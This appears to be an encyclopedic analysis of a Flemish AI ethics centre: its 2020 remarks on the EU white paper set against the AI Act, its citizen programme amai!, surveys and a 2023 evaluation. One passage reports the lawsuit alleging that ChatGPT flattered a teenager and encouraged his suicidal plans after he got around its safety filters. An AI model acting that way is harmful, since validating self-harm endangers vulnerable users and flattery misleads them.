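The European Commission set out its ideas in the *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), more than a year before it proposed the AI Act. The Commission wanted an "ecosystem of excellence", meaning research, skills and investment, and an "ecosystem of trust", meaning rules. The public could respond to the paper from 19 February to 14 June 2020.

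The centre held its own consultation on 4 June, ten days before the deadline. Its *European Commission AI white paper* (2020) describes the participants only as a panel of experts from Flanders. It reports that "certain representatives" found the definition of AI too broad, so at least some participants probably spoke for organisations. The centre gives no names or numbers, which makes it hard to tell whether the panel included, say, a trade union or a patients' group. It published eight remarks in its own name and credited none of them to KU Leuven or the other partners.

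| The centre's remarks in 2020 | The AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Define terms such as social welfare and human dignity | Defines neither |
| Define AI by scale, actions and consequences | Defines AI mainly by what a system does |
| Make plans for ethics and law as concrete as those for the economy | Sets binding duties with starting dates |
| Train employees, officials and the wider public | Covers staff and supervisors, but hardly the public |
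| Use the UN's Sustainable Development Goals to steer innovation | Gives the goals no such role |
| Address military AI and systems with both civilian and military uses | Excludes purely military systems but covers civilian use of the others |
| Protect all fundamental rights against AI risks, not just some | Sets strict rules for listed uses only |
| Take account of COVID-19 | Has no separate part on it |

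The final AI Act's definition of AI is closer to the centre's position than the Commission's 2021 proposal was. The panel thought that a definition based on infrastructure would quickly become outdated. The proposal relied on a list of techniques, such as machine learning and statistical methods. The final Act drops that list and covers systems that infer from their input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Scale and consequences matter later, when the Act sorts systems by risk.

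The remark on training was also partly successful. The centre wanted employers to prepare employees for automation through retraining and lifelong learning, and regulators to have the skills to check AI systems. The Act requires national supervisors to have staff with a thorough understanding of AI. *Artificiële intelligentie in het lokaal bestuur*, a guide from the association of Flemish municipalities (VVSG), points out that the literacy duty covers the staff of public bodies as well as companies. But for workers whose jobs might change or disappear, the centre had in mind much more than knowing how to use an AI system. People affected by AI did gain a right to complain to a supervisor. The centre had also wanted governments to tell them about such rights.

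The centre's sharpest remark was that the Commission's approach implied an "untenable hierarchy of rights", in which privacy and data protection would get more European protection against AI than other rights. The centre wanted requirements for every use of AI with a relevant impact on equality or fundamental rights. The Act instead lists high-risk uses. The list includes software that sets prices for life or health insurance, but not software that sets prices for car insurance, even if it charges people in poor neighbourhoods more. Privacy and anti-discrimination law still apply to car insurers.

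None of this proves that the centre influenced the law. The Commission received more than 1,200 responses to its white paper, many from organisations with similar concerns, and Parliament and the member states later rewrote much of the proposal. The centre's response is better evidence of its own views in 2020. It wanted stricter and broader rules than the Commission had outlined, and at least an explanation of why the Commission had left out military AI.

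### Comment in the press

In 2025, the Flemish newspaper De Morgen interviewed Rob Heyman and Jan De Bruyne about the lawsuit against OpenAI over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Heyman, a researcher at VUB, has coordinated the centre, and De Bruyne works on AI and liability at KU Leuven. An academic's comments in an interview do not necessarily represent the centre's position, even when the academic's research group helps to run it, and neither man's comments bind the three universities.

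Raine's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT validated and encouraged their son's suicidal plans and helped him to carry them out. Their claims include unsafe product design and wrongful death. OpenAI denies responsibility. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, the company argues that Raine broke the terms of use and deliberately got around the safety filters, and that ChatGPT referred him to support more than 100 times. The family accuses OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users.

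The legal dispute is therefore largely about whether a company may blame the user when its safeguards fail. European law is changing on this point. A 2024 EU directive on product liability explicitly treats software as a product, but it applies only to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product. A family could argue that a company should expect teenagers to try to get around a filter. The company could still ask the court to reduce its liability by arguing that the user was partly at fault.

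More than 100 referrals show that the system often recognised signs of danger, but they leave open the ethical question of why the conversations could continue for so long, and whether a chatbot should at some point stop or bring in a person.

The case falls outside most of the centre's usual work. Its cards, courses and advice on AI governance are suited to settings where an employer or public body decides how people use a system. A teenager who talks to a chatbot at home has no project team or head of service to make that decision. The centre can reach parents, teachers and teenagers through a newspaper interview, but this gives them far less practical help than a company gets from a three-day course.

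The centre has since taken up another subject of public debate, digital sovereignty, which concerns how far Europe depends on foreign technology. It treats the subject much as it treats the AI Act. It advertised a workshop for 8 December 2026 in which participants assess their current position and decide what they want to achieve.

### The public and amai!

The centre's most sustained work with citizens is in amai!, a programme named after a Flemish exclamation of surprise. The centre leads it with Scivil, the Flemish knowledge centre for citizen science. When amai! started, it invited people to submit questions and ideas for AI in climate, health, mobility and work, with no technical knowledge required. VUB's *Project brings citizens and experts together to develop AI solutions* gives the example of a spam filter, which began with someone wondering whether a computer could sort out unwanted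 emails.

Media & Learning's *Amai! Inclusive AI Education for the Digitally Vulnerable* reports more than 1,000 ideas, collected at workshops, lectures and science festivals. Experts reviewed proposals based on these ideas, and citizens then helped choose which projects to fund and stayed involved while researchers developed them. *From Idea to Impact*, by Duerinckx, Bers and colleagues, presents this as a four-phase funding model with public calls, joint design and citizen juries. At one earlier count, people had submitted 988 ideas, and 14 were becoming projects. Such a low share is normal for a funding programme, but it means that most participants had no say beyond submitting an idea.

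In 2026, amai! introduced the Impactbooster, a grant of up to 30,000 euros for involving citizens in AI research or innovation. It supports at most five projects a year, for a maximum of 150,000 euros. Applicants must already have AI funding from a Flemish subsidy programme. The reviewers are staff of the centre and Scivil who have no other role in the scheme.

The conditions are stricter than those of many participation schemes. Citizens must have a demonstrable influence on the project, for example by refining the research questions, testing prototypes or setting conditions for its use, and amai! excludes communication or marketing without meaningful interaction. In a project on home-care software, nurses and patients could decide that the system may suggest a visit but never cancel one. They would find it much harder to stop the project, because its funding is already committed under another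 programme.

The aims of amai! are similar. The Impactbooster is meant to increase "technology acceptance" as well as participation, and VUB describes amai!'s general aim for 2024 and 2025 as raising public support for AI in Flanders. Informing people about AI can raise support, but some will like it less once they know more. If a citizen panel rejected an application for good reasons, the debate would be a success, but it would be disappointing if judged by public support for AI.

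### Surveys of attitudes and use

Surveys could show whether public opinion is changing. Tracking attitudes to AI is one of the centre's tasks, according to CPDP's speaker profile *Sultan Erdogan*. In *Algoritmes en Artificiële Intelligentie in een medische context*, Martens, De Wolf and Evens of the centre's partner group at Ghent University examined how Flemish citizens perceive medical AI and what they think of it. A separate study of medical AI makes sense because a person who happily accepts film suggestions from Netflix may feel differently about a computer's estimate of their health.

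The figures on the wider population come from imec's annual Digimeter, not from a survey by the centre. ITdaily's *Between optimism, realism, and cynicism* reports that 43% of people in Flanders actively used AI tools in 2025. Only 10% considered companies such as Meta and Google good stewards of personal data. That result concerns the large platforms, not AI itself, but it suggests that widespread use of technology is a poor measure of trust.

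The government's own survey of companies, Departement WEWIS's *AI-Barometer*, measures their use of AI and their expertise. The 2025 edition is based on a random sample of 9,610 Flemish companies, of which 2,915, or about 30%, gave usable answers. Neither survey can isolate the centre's effect, which would require comparing people or companies that had used its guidance with similar ones that had not.

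### The 2023 evaluation

The government has had the Flemish AI plan evaluated once, by the consultancy Technopolis, and the results appeared in September 2023. *De evaluatie van het Vlaams Beleidsplan Artificiële Intelligentie* (van der Graaf, Scholten and colleagues, 2023) focuses mainly on the research part and its links with the rest of the plan. It gives less attention to supporting policy, which includes the centre.

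The evaluators concluded that the centre, VAIA and amai! had made progress towards the aims of supporting policy, and that the people they interviewed were positive about all three. The study did not cover whether citizens had become more aware of AI or professionals more knowledgeable, and this remained unclear. The praise is only modest evidence, because people who know a small free service well enough to discuss it in an interview are likely to appreciate it, and they can't tell evaluators much about the companies that have never heard of it.

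Supporting policy seemed to have limited contact with the other two parts of the plan. The strongest connection was VAIA's doctoral school, because some of its people also worked in the research programme. The centre worked with researchers where necessary. Van der Graaf and colleagues blamed the weak links on the plan's design, which gave each part its own organisations, funding and aims.

The centre and VAIA each had a steering group, in addition to the steering committee for the whole plan, and largely the same parties sat on all three. The evaluators called this inefficient but found no sign that it made the plan ineffective. Some members of the main committee were often absent, and in practice it served more as a sounding board than as a coordinator.

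Van der Graaf and colleagues' most serious criticism was that the plan had no measurable targets. They considered its overall aim, to stimulate digitalisation and AI adoption, so general that it was relatively easy to achieve. They advised the department to set specific targets for each part, choose one or two indicators for the whole plan and measure how well the parts worked together. They also recommended simpler management and a single contact point, so that companies with a question would not first have to find out which organisation dealt with it.

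The Impactbooster now connects amai! directly to projects in other Flemish AI programmes, the kind of link the evaluators found lacking. Responsible AI is a theme throughout the new research programme for 2024 to 2028, which gives the centre an obvious subject to share with the researchers. The barometer showed almost no growth in companies' use of AI between 2021 and 2022, but by 2025 a majority of Flemish companies used it. The spread of ChatGPT and similar products is a much more likely explanation for this growth than anything the centre did.

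There is less sign of progress on targets. The centre works from an annual plan, as CPDP mentions, but the government cannot learn from a list of activities what they achieved. The covenant that Diependaele announced for 2026 would be a suitable place for targets. A useful target could be simple. For example, the centre could ask organisations six months after a course or workshop whether they had changed anything as a result.

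### Whether the centre can advise against AI

The government set up the centre as part of a plan to speed up the adoption of AI, so the centre may be slow to advise against AI. No critic seems to have made this objection in print, but it is a reasonable inference from the policy documents. Departement EWI's *Plan van aanpak voor de in 2023 geplande evaluaties* (2022) summarises the policy note for 2019 to 2024, in which the government wanted business and society to introduce AI "faster and responsibly" (in translation). The centre's task was to clarify the ethical aspects. Its stated aim of achieving the greatest benefits from AI also presupposes that AI has benefits.

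Mireille Hildebrandt, a law professor at VUB, gave a more sceptical response to the 2020 white paper. She argued that no one should assume AI to be beneficial without mathematical and empirical proof. According to a summary of her feedback by LSTS, a VUB research group, Europe should promote the uptake only of reliable AI that does what its makers claim, rather than of AI as such. She also wanted precaution where the effects were uncertain, and a say for the people who might suffer them. The centre argued about the direction of innovation and the rules for it, but did not question the goal of more AI.

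Still, the centre's published positions are not those of a promotional agency. In 2020 it criticised the Commission for having clearer plans for excellence than for trust, and asked for legal requirements that would have made some uses of AI more expensive or impossible. Its researchers work for universities, not the department, and can publish and speak in their own names. Hildebrandt's response came from one of the universities that run the centre, so scepticism about AI is possible there.

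This protection has limits. A professor with a permanent post can criticise a minister more easily than a researcher whose contract depends on the centre's grant. The positions described here are a weak test of the centre's independence, since neither the Commission nor OpenAI pays that grant. Advice against an AI project of the Flemish government would be a harder test. None of the six points in the centre's 2026 vision for the Flemish administration names a use the administration should refuse.

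There is also a practical case for the centre's tone. Companies are more likely to show an unfinished plan to an adviser who wants it to succeed than to a known opponent of AI, and they may take that adviser's warnings more seriously. But this only works if the centre does sometimes advise against a plan, and such advice rarely becomes public.

The wrong target could make the problem worse. The evaluators suggested the percentage of companies that use at least one AI technology as an example of an indicator for the whole plan, and they wanted every part of the plan to contribute to the chosen indicators. If the centre persuaded a company that a simple reminder service would work better than the prediction software it was about to buy, the company would save money and its customers would keep their data private, but the centre would not have helped raise that percentage.
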